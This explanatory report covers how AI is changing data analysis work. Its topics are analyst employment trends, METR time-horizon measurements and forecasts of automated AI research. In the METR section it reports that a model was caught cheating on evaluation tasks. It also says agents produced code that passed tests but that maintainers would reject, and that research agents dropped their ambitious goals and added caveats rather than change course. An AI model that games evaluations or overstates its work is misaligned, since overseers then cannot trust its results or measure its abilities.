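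Results on problems with known answers are encouraging. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) describes an AI critic that graded 231 estimates of causal effects using diagnostic checks. The 192 estimates it passed had clearly smaller errors and more trustworthy uncertainty ranges than the 39 it rejected.

The critic is hardest to rely on when experts would also disagree. Gao and Xiao had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a second company, repeat the whole assessment of the ten papers, and it reached the same overall verdict on six. Three of the four disagreements were about which significance test to use. On paper H, the first system found that no specification survived, while the second found that 38% did. The fourth disagreement, on paper I, occurred because the second model never proposed controlling for the groups' existing trends. Without that control,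 46% of specifications survived instead of 10%.

Checking an analysis also involves choices that can affect the results. For paper A, the AI code reviewer had the system change the window for a set of placebo comparisons. This was reasonable because most of the nearby windows had included the real event. But with the change, the joint test of all 216 specifications went from not significant (p = 0.09 and 0.12 on its two versions) to significant (p = 0.035 and 0.006).

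### What the expert still decides

The blind test proposed at the start, in which experts judge AI and human work without knowing which is which, would not catch the volume problem. Reviewers could reasonably accept both a report that volume rose by 6.1% a year and one that it fell by 4.6%. The same could happen with reports from two human analysts, so this is not a reason to hold AI to a higher standard. But a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that a second run would reach the same conclusion.

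Some of the choices don't need a statistician. If the agent had asked "dollars or shares?" before it started, a one-word reply from the user could have removed 95% of the disagreement. An agent could also have reported both figures, but the 150 agents had to put a single estimate for each question in their results file, and many users also ask for a single number.

The case for removing the expert is strongest for choices that need technical knowledge but have settled answers. In a comparison of three models on four of the papers, the models agreed where textbooks agree about the decisive choice and split where several tests are defensible. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, twice declined to endorse any headline p-value. An expert ruling on the cases where the models split would add another opinion. It would be more honest to report how the result varies with the choice of test, which is affordable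 at $56 a paper.

The harder problem is that a list of alternatives includes only those that some model generated. In the cases Gao and Xiao observed, leaving out an important option always made the published result look more robust than it was, and an unsupervised user would have no way to notice the omission. They recommend pooling proposals from several models, which helps with habits peculiar to one company's model but not with those that all the models share. Human teams produce alternatives less systematically, but for now they produce different ones. If most analysts came to rely on Codex, nearly all of a hundred studies of SPY's trading volume would report a fall, and few dissenting results would prompt anyone to ask what "volume" meant.

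## How fast is AI changing analysts' work and jobs?

By late 2026 more than 40% of American workers used AI in their jobs, but most firms that had adopted it used it for only a few things. Job postings for data analysts were more than a third below their pre-pandemic level. AI may have caused some of the fall, but economists disagree about how much.

### What AI could help with and what people use it for

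In March 2026 Anthropic estimated that AI could speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, a group that includes statisticians and data scientists, and that people were giving 33% of the tasks to its model Claude.

The two figures measure different things. The 94% comes from 2023 ratings of whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. A task scores 1 if the model can do this alone, 0.5 if it also needs other software, and 0 otherwise. A person may still spend half the original time on a task that scores 1, so 94% is not the share of work that AI could take over.

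The 33% includes only tasks that appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude. Tasks that people hand over completely count in full, and tasks they do together with Claude count half. If analysts used Claude for everything but always worked alongside it, the figure would be only 50%. The measure also misses people who use ChatGPT or Copilot instead. The gap between actual and potential use is therefore probably smaller than the gap between the two numbers.

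Coverage was much higher in some occupations, at 75% for computer programmers and 67% for data entry keyers, whose main task is to read documents and type in their contents.

Surveys by organisations that don't sell AI give widely varying estimates of its use. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), collects several. The Census Bureau estimates that about 20% of US firms use AI. In a national household survey, over 40% of employed people said they used it at work, while a survey of executives put the share of employees using it at over 80%.

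Most of the spread comes from what each survey counts. Suppose a town has eight firms with 10 workers each and two with 160 each, and only the two large firms use AI. Then 20% of firms use AI, but 80% of workers are at a firm that does. If half the workers at those two firms use it, 40% of the town's workers use AI.

These surveys cover the whole workforce. Firms most often use AI in sales and marketing, IT, strategy, finance and accounting, and several of these departments employ many analysts, so analysts probably use it more than the average worker. Hao and coauthors, cited by SIEPR, found that scientists who adopt AI tools publish more papers but that adoption reduces the number of topics studied. Project APE's agents were similarly narrow, relying heavily on one method.

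So far, AI use has had little visible effect on the number of jobs. Only 5% of firms in the Census data reported any effect on employment, and as many reported gains as losses. A large Danish study found that AI had changed which tasks workers did and how they spent their time, but not yet their employment, hours or earnings.

### Fewer postings for data jobs

US job postings for data and analytics were 37% lower on 2 October 2026 than on 1 February 2020, based on an index from Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. The index, set to 100 on the earlier date, stood at 63.1 for data and analytics and 99.4 for all US postings. In early May 2026, postings in about half of all sectors were above their pre-pandemic level, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2026).

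Job postings can fall even if the number of jobs doesn't, because a firm that keeps all its analysts and needs no new ones posts nothing. The job site Indeed also sorts postings into sectors by job title, so if employers start to call the same work "AI engineering", it may drop out of the data and analytics count.

Over-hiring during the pandemic could explain a fall of this size even if AI had no effect. Suppose a firm normally hires ten analysts a year, but hires 18 a year in 2021 and 2022. If it corrects for the 16 extra analysts over the next four years, it hires six a year, and its own index stands at 60. But hiring should recover once the surplus has gone, so this explanation gets weaker each year the index stays low.

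Interest rates are another possible explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and firms often hire less when borrowing is expensive. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) attributed that year's white-collar layoffs partly to a post-pandemic correction and partly to technology that might be automating routine professional work.

AI is at least as good at writing software as at analysing data, yet SIEPR reports that job postings for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations in the year to mid-2026. If AI were the main reason for the weakness in data jobs, developers should be doing badly too.

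Employers cited AI in 121,401 announced job cuts in the first ten months of 2026, more than double the total for all of 2025, according to IBTimes Australia's *What Jobs Will AI Replace the Most in 2027?*. Some of these firms may have wanted to save money for AI investment or to undo earlier over-hiring, and blaming AI looks better to investors than admitting a hiring mistake.

### Young workers

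The strongest evidence that AI is reducing employment concerns workers in their early twenties. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used payroll records covering 25 million US workers. British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* summarises their 2025 result as a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 35 and over in the same occupations, employment grew by 6% to 9%. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), the three researchers put employment among young workers in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers.

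Critics objected to the timing. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) and a second paper both found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after interest rates rose but before ChatGPT existed. When Brynjolfsson and his coauthors then controlled for other influences, the decline among young workers became notable only in 2024. That weakens the claim about 2022 but makes it more plausible that AI caused the later part of the decline, since by 2024 the models were much better and more widely used.

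Remote work also makes it harder to isolate AI's effect in the later period. The junior share of new hires has fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, according to British Progress. Similar falls in four different economies probably have a common cause. That could be AI, but it could also be the shift to remote work in all four countries, because beginners learn more slowly at home and are worth less to an employer.

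Anthropic studied hiring using a US government survey that interviews the same people repeatedly. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds start jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI has averaged 14% below its 2022 level. The result was barely statistically significant, and Anthropic found no such fall for older workers. Some young people who were not hired may have stayed in another job or gone back to university.

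None of these studies looks at data analysts separately, and the best-known declines are among software developers and customer service staff. Those declines are still a reason to expect trouble for junior analysts first, because junior analysts do much of the routine cleaning, computing and drafting that agents now do well.

### The official projections

The US government expects most analytical occupations to grow. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, cover the decade to 2035. These are the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for some of the people who analyse data, program computers or type in records:

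| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected jobs in 2035 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | 275,600 | 371,000 | +34.6% |
| Statisticians | 31,300 | 34,700 | +11.0% |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 952,700 | 1,019,000 | +7.0% |
| Economists | 18,600 | 19,500 | +4.7% |
| Statistical assistants | 5,100 | 5,000 | −1.8% |
| Computer programmers | 110,800 | 102,700 | −7.3% |
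| Data entry keyers | 131,800 | 98,200 | −25.5% |
| All US jobs | 170.3 million | 176.2 million | +3.5% |

The bureau expects firms to need data scientists to develop, improve and use AI. It projects a gain of 95,400 data scientist jobs, more than twice the combined loss of programmer and data entry keyer jobs. Those two occupations are the nearest modern equivalents of Cambridge's human computers and keypunch operators.

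These figures are weak evidence against large-scale automation because the bureau assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. It says its methods would be unlikely to give reasonable results if progress were much faster. Someone who expects AI to do most quantitative research by 2030 is disputing that assumption, so the 34.6% figure can't show whether they are right.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also sorts occupations into four categories of exposure to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, it warns that the categories are not forecasts of job losses or adoption. Three of their five sources reflect what AI could do in mid-2023 or earlier.

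Even job counts are hard to compare over time because job titles change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics earlier projected that the number of statisticians would rise from 37,200 in 2016 to 49,800 in 2026. The 2025 count was 31,300, but the old classification had no separate occupation for data scientists, who now outnumber statisticians by almost nine to one. Public spending also affects the number of statisticians. The federal government is their largest employer, with 17% of them in 2024 according to the bureau's *Mathematicians and Statisticians*, and the bureau expects federal employment to shrink by 3.4%.

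### Could ten economists do the work of 35?

In 2026 economists began to argue about how AI would affect their own jobs. Jason Furman chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, when it had 35 people. He now thinks about ten could do much of its work with current AI, according to Realtid's *Ekonomerna räknade på AI:s påverkan*, a Swedish report of a *Financial Times* article.

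Mint's *AI advising the White House?*, an opinion piece by a former CEA economist, recounts that Furman first said he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" use AI instead of hiring 20 economists. He meant mainly recent graduates and graduate students. After objections, he proposed an "AI-intensive CEA with only a skeleton staff". He admitted that by this logic his own junior job at the CEA under Bill Clinton would have been cut too. To show what AI can already do, he built a website, Econvitals, with economic dashboards, memos, briefings and research papers.

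Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who worked with Furman, replied that besides doing technical work, junior staff question weak ideas, see how to improve a project and help it reach new audiences.

The *Mint* article argues that the council's most important job is to stop bad ideas, and that AI models tend not to object to them. The economist Kenneth Arrow often said that the most valuable thing he had ever done was to write a memo, as a CEA staffer in the 1960s, against widening the Panama Canal with an atomic bomb. The author's hardest project began when the president asked how nearly half of Americans could be unable to cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something, seven years into a recovery. The figure came from a Fed survey. The staff had no good answer, so they pulled every dataset they could find and wrote several memos. Most of the difficulty was in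 working out what the number meant, and no one could have fully defined that question for them in advance.

Much depends on whether the remaining staff can do the challenging that was done by the people an employer cuts. Suppose each of the 25 people Furman would do without spent 80% of their time on tables and drafts, which AI could take over, and 20% on challenging other people's work. That 20% adds up to five full-time jobs, so the ten who stayed would have to spend half their time on it, or the council would lose some of it.

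Neither side has measured this. The 2024 reproduction experiment somewhat supports Sahm's position, since teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors as teams that used ChatGPT. But the chatbots in that experiment are now old, and more recent AI reviewers have caught serious mistakes in code. A better test would give junior economists and current models a mix of flawed and sound policy proposals and count how often each group objected to each kind.

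Jonathan Portes, an economist at King's College London, used to employ a part-time researcher to study how Britain's migration rules after Brexit affected the labour market. This year he updated the study himself in a few weeks with AI. Michael Saunders of the consultancy Oxford Economics says that economics teams had shrunk sharply over several decades before AI arrived, and that AI could shrink them further. His chief executive, McFee (2026), is more optimistic. In *How AI is changing the role of economists*, he expects AI to shift where economists add value without replacing them, though he runs a company that sells their work.

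If Furman is right about junior staff, another problem is where future senior economists would come from. Furman himself began as a junior. One firm can save money by hiring only experienced people, but if every firm does this, there will eventually be fewer of them to hire.

### Why people keep doing work that AI can do

Checking takes time, and it can use up much of what an agent saves. Suppose an analysis takes a person ten hours by hand. An agent does it in minutes, a person takes three hours to check it, and if it is wrong the person does it again by hand. With an agent that is right 90% of the time, the average is

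3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4 hours

At the 58% success rate OpenAI reported for its agents on analysis tasks, the work takes an average of 7.2 hours. Even an agent that is right 99% of the time leaves 3.1 hours of work, nearly all of it checking. If checking takes as long as the original analysis, the agent saves no time.

The next step is to stop checking the agent's work, and whether that makes sense depends on the cost of a mistake. If a check takes three hours of an analyst's time, costing £150, and a wrong answer costs £10,000, skipping the check saves money only when the agent is wrong less than 1.5% of the time. A much less accurate agent would be good enough for a chart in an internal newsletter. People will therefore probably stop checking the least important analyses first and the most important ones last.

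Confidential data also cause delays, because hospitals, banks and tax offices may not be allowed to send some of their records to an AI company. They can run a model on their own computers, but then they have to buy and maintain the system. Keeping the data from the model also has a drawback, and may be why GPT-5.2 rarely dropped outliers when it repeated the 164-team finance study.

Some analyses also need a named person to answer for them. The international guideline on statistics in clinical trials, ICH E9, assumes that a qualified statistician is responsible for all the statistical work. That person has to understand the analysis well enough to defend it, which takes time even when it contains no mistakes. Someone who reports that trading volume fell should be able to explain why they counted shares rather than dollars. Saying that an AI agent chose the measure is a poor explanation,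 and the agent can't lose its job or reputation if the number is wrong.

Disorganisation can also slow adoption. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School says that only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed, possibly because of faulty data or untrained staff. Employees without training use AI "like glorified Google", he told the Harvard Gazette in *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026), and a disappointed manager may then lose interest. He thinks this is temporary and expects cheaper, more specialised agents to raise adoption. Similarly, firms invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but measurable economic returns did not appear until the late 1990s, after firms had bought more software, retrained workers and reorganised.

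Adoption could also speed up suddenly in a recession. A firm that cuts analysts then has a strong reason to try managing with AI, and if it succeeds it may never hire them back. Furman raised this possibility, which he said "terrifies" him, on 12 November 2026 in a discussion with the economists Paul Krugman and Jared Bernstein, reported in IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*.

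## When do forecasters expect AI to do this work?

Few forecasts are about data analysis itself. The most closely related ones cover software tasks, AI research or office work as a whole, and give dates from 2027 to 2050. Some forecasters extend a trend in what AI can do, and some poll experts. Others estimate how soon AI will automate AI research, because they expect it to automate other work soon after.

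### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed this measure because it was unclear what rising benchmark scores meant for real work.

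METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If H is four hours and k is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour.

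An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours is expected to succeed on about half of four-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The four hours is the time people need for the task, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

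### Extending the trend

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, its future value is

horizon = start × 2^(months ÷ doubling time)

In May 2026 METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 3.1 hours. A working month, about 167 hours, is 54 times as long, or 5.75 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will reach a working month in 40 months, about September 2029. If it doubles every four months, the date is about April 2028.

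The right doubling time is uncertain. METR found a doubling every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. When it revised its tasks in early 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and its estimate since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. Part of the apparent acceleration therefore depends on which tasks METR includes.

METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is still doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no success rate, but it is probably 50%, METR's usual headline figure.

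An estimate at 80% comes from the writer Ramez Naam. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a rule of thumb that links a model's overall benchmark score to its METR horizon. His comparison with OpenAI's internal data implies an 80% horizon of about 8.8 hours in October 2026. These starting points give the following dates for a working month:

| Starting point | Doublings needed | At four months each | At seven months each |
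|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours at 80% success, May 2026 | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| 8.8 hours at 80% success, October 2026 | 4.25 | March 2028 | April 2029 |
| 40 hours at probably 50% success, September 2026 | 2.1 | May 2027 | November 2027 |

Updating the starting value for the 80% horizon moves the forecast date by only a few months. Accepting 50% success instead of 80% brings the date forward by about a year, but an expert would have to check everything from a system that fails half the time. Even at 80% success, one study in five would be wrong. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, and those tasks would have to be very short.

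The doubling time may not stay constant either. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon grows from 3.1 hours to a working month in 18 months instead of 23. It would become infinite after 40 months, because the doubling times add up to 4 / 0.1 = 40. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report that people strongly disagree about whether the trend bends upwards like this, and that the answer can change forecasts vastly. Their forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, used to rely on time horizons to predict when AI would automate coding. They add that nobody knows what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would.

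### How reliable are the longest measurements?

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used until November. To find a model's 50% horizon, it needs some tasks that the model usually fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in that set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those; the other times were estimates. If a model solves most of the 31, the curve of its success rate against task length crosses 50% beyond the data, and small changes in the results greatly change the measured horizon.

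METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom. If the horizon doubles every four months, uncertainty about the starting point alone can shift a forecast by up to 15 months.

Cheating can affect the estimates even more. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested. The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

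The November update includes much longer tasks, which should help with the 16-hour problem. But the times for those tasks are still estimates, and METR notes in the report's title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Do software tasks predict data analysis?

METR's tasks have clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. A question such as whether trading volume rose has no such criterion until someone decides whether to measure volume in dollars or shares. A test-writer would have to make that choice in advance, so the test would not measure whether an agent can make it.

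METR makes a similar point about its own work. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. In one check, listed in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent agents' code that had passed the tests.

METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation resembles framing a research question, since both involve deciding what is worth measuring, so the evaluation result is more relevant to quantitative research than the coding results are.

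METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, although it has found similar growth rates in the fields it has examined. If the horizon for data analysis were a tenth as long as the one for software but grew at the same rate, it would reach any given length 3.3 doublings later. The delay would be 13 months if horizons double every four months, or 23 months if they double every seven.

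OpenAI's internal figures suggest that the automation of data analysis may not lag behind that of software, since its agents did better on analysis tasks than on building infrastructure. But researchers had chosen which tasks to hand over, so someone had usually framed the question already.

### A time horizon from real work

OpenAI's figures also allow a rough comparison with METR's trend. Its agents' unaided success rates in October, 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour ones, were up from 23% and 13% in March 2026. Treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and putting METR's curve through them, gives these estimates:

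| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew about as fast as METR's trend, but the 80% horizon barely grew. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every 19 months, it would reach a working month in about 2041, compared with 2030 if it doubled every five months.

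A curve through two points gives a crude estimate, especially at 80%, which is far above all four success rates, but Naam got a similar result. After allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine for Google. His benchmark-based estimate for OpenAI is 33 times as long as the real-world one.

Part of that gap arises because METR's human testers, like new hires, know little about the project and so take longer than a colleague who knows it well. Naam cites an estimate that they could take up to ten times as long, which would still leave a threefold gap.

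The tasks that researchers give agents also change as the agents improve. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this may explain some of the rise in success rates. Progress would look faster than it was if researchers have learned which tasks suit agents, and slower if they have begun to hand over harder ones.

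### What panels expect

A panel of forecasters can consider things that a trend leaves out, such as regulation, costs and messy work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting competitions.

The survey asked when an AI system would reach 80% success on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, so reaching eight hours would take 2.4 doublings. The median forecasts imply a doubling roughly every 21 months for experts and every 11 months for superforecasters, so both groups expected progress to slow from METR's historical rate of one doubling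 every seven months. The 3.1-hour measurement came out three days before the survey closed, so most answers probably did not reflect it.

The question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) used a much stricter standard. A commercial system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost no more than five times as much as human labour. More than half of the panel also has to agree that such a system exists.

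The median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80%, and the median year, if it does happen, at 2050. People often quote 2050 without the condition. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the probability by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

On the same condition, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance would therefore reach 50% around 2057, though this is approximate because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047.

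The word "every" probably matters most for data analysis. A system that did all of a statistician's work but failed at one other desk job would not count as AGI, so a panellist could, without contradiction, expect AI to replace most data analysts in 2032 and AGI to arrive in 2050. The survey had no questions about single occupations.

### Forecasting from AI research itself

Much AI research is quantitative work in which someone chooses an experiment, runs it, and works out what the numbers mean. If AI did this well, it could also speed up the development of better AI, and forecasts based on past trends would then underestimate the pace of progress.

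The most dramatic recent forecasts followed a METR investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and judged that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026.

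Five days later the AI Futures Project changed its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI's contribution alone now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. They start from METR's rough estimate that progress has doubled in speed overall, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. If the 80% applies on a logarithmic scale, so that speed-ups multiply, AI's contribution is a factor of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7.

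Lifland and colleagues forecast two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. All of the forecasters now think this will probably arrive in 2027. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and they give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately and substantially slows AI development, although the forecasters argue that companies should.

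They used several methods to date the AI researcher:

- Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's automation ratings, the measure by which Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
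- Running the group's full model, and keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027.

The forecasting methods mostly agree, but several rely on data from Anthropic. If the company's recent acceleration has a temporary cause, several of the forecast dates will be wrong for the same reason.

In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Lifland and colleagues respond by keeping only the runs of their model that fit the new number, but a result this unlikely also suggests that the model may be wrong. They discuss how it might be wrong and call that analysis highly preliminary.

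Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's progress had only about doubled. The employees' estimates may be too high, but both figures could be right if work that AI cannot speed up now limits progress, as preparing the data did once computers took over the arithmetic.

### Is the speed-up limited to tasks that are easy to check?

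Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's researchers thought they might be overstating the acceleration, because it might hold only for well-specified tasks that a program or language model can grade. Chan and Huamani also report the possibility that Anthropic had understated its earlier progress.

The Princeton-led experiment in which experts rejected two AI-written papers supports the first of these concerns. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents proposed research directions that impressed the experts, then dropped them after trying them on low-quality or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day, although they had six. Both spent less than half of their budget for AI model use and finished hours before the deadline. The agents'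 own AI reviewers had raised many of the experts' objections, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course.

OpenAI's researchers differ on how much AI contributes to their ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the researchers who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long, while others said that agents lack research taste and produce low-quality work that needs close checking.

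Success also varied with the kind of work. OpenAI reports that agents completed 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, 35% of jobs launching them, and 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve its models. Monitoring, which had the highest success rate, is close to routine data analysis because it involves watching numbers and spotting problems.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company set a goal in autumn 2025 of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and announced that it had done so on time. That makes the 2028 date more believable, but the date is a target, not a forecast, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has been met. People still direct the intern, so to reach the 2028 goal, agents would also have to choose research directions.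 High-level planning by agents was still rare in the September data.

### How much of the gap do definitions explain?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that people who argue about AI timelines often mean different things. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. A simpler model that METR's Thomas Kwa published in February 2026 predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. These are the main forecasts with their definitions:

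| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, AI researcher | A company prefers AI researchers to the best human team working without AI | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, top-expert AI | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI's target | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| METR's trend | 80% success on software tasks of a working month | 2028–2029 |
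| Forecasting Research Institute, long tasks | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2028 (superforecasters), 2030 (experts) |
| Kwa's model | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | AI beats strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, and most of the panel agrees that it does | 2050 (experts), if before 2100 |

Different definitions explain only part of the gap between the 2027 and 2050 forecasts. The 2027 forecast is about one kind of work at a few companies, and the 2050 forecast is about every desk job. The top-expert forecast is easier to compare with the panel's, because its standard is about as high and in some ways higher. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance of meeting that standard before 2028, while the panel's answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039. The panel's rules on cost and agreement might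 add a few years, but they can't account for most of that difference.

The two groups mainly disagree about what happens after AI learns to do AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect that AI to build systems that can do everything else within months, so they think the choice of milestone shifts the date by perhaps a year. Someone who doubts this could accept that AI will do AI research in 2027 and still expect AGI in 2050, since an AI company can find out in hours whether a change improved a model, while most professions get slower and vaguer feedback. For that person, different definitions would explain nearly all of the gap between the forecasts.

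Timing probably explains some of the difference too. The panel answered in the spring, six months before METR's report on Anthropic. In August 2026 the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, but by November every forecaster in the update expected one in 2027. If the report caused that shift, a new survey of the panel might also produce earlier dates, although the panelists draw on a wider range of evidence and may change their forecasts less.

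Data analysis falls between these definitions. It is much narrower than all desk work, and agents are already fairly good at many of its tasks. But while an AI company can test an idea by retraining a model, an economist who estimates the effect of DACA can't rerun the policy to check the estimate. So an AI system could become an excellent AI researcher by learning from thousands of quick experiments and still get little practice at the judgements that divided the 146 teams of economists.

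## How accurate were earlier predictions?

In 1987, Gale expected commercial expert systems to handle all of their users' routine statistical problems within about ten years, but they did not. Most later predictions about data analysts also missed their deadlines or were too vague to score. Recent forecasts of AI's benchmark scores were more accurate, and most of their large errors were underestimates.

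### What data scientists expected

In May 2015 KDnuggets, a website for people who work with data, asked its readers when software would take over most of the expert-level tasks of data scientists. Of the 255 voters, 51% answered ten years or less, meaning by May 2025, and 19% answered "never" (KDnuggets, *Data Scientists Automated and Unemployed by 2025?*, 2015).

Readers soon objected that "expert-level" had no definition. One of them, Katharina Morik, argued that the expert level always lies just above whatever machines can do, so it rises each time they improve. Gregory Piatetsky of KDnuggets proposed defining it as the work PhD-level data scientists were doing in 2015. By that fixed standard, the majority was wrong. In 2025 DS-STAR got only 45% of the hard DABStep questions right, and judges accepted 2.5% of the best agent's freelance projects. But the voters were right about one part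 of the work, because by then AutoML tools could fit a predictive model to a tidy table nearly as well as an expert.

KDnuggets repeated the question in early 2020, and 58% of 636 voters said ten years or less, according to KDnuggets' *When Will AutoML replace Data Scientists?* (2020). The median answer was eight to nine years, compared with just under ten in 2015. In less than five years, the expected date had therefore moved later by roughly three and a half years, from early 2025 to about 2028 or 2029. Voters with AutoML experience gave both extreme answers more often. Among those who had done at least two AutoML projects, 12% thought the automation had already happened and 20% thought it never would, compared with 7% and 16% of those who had done none.

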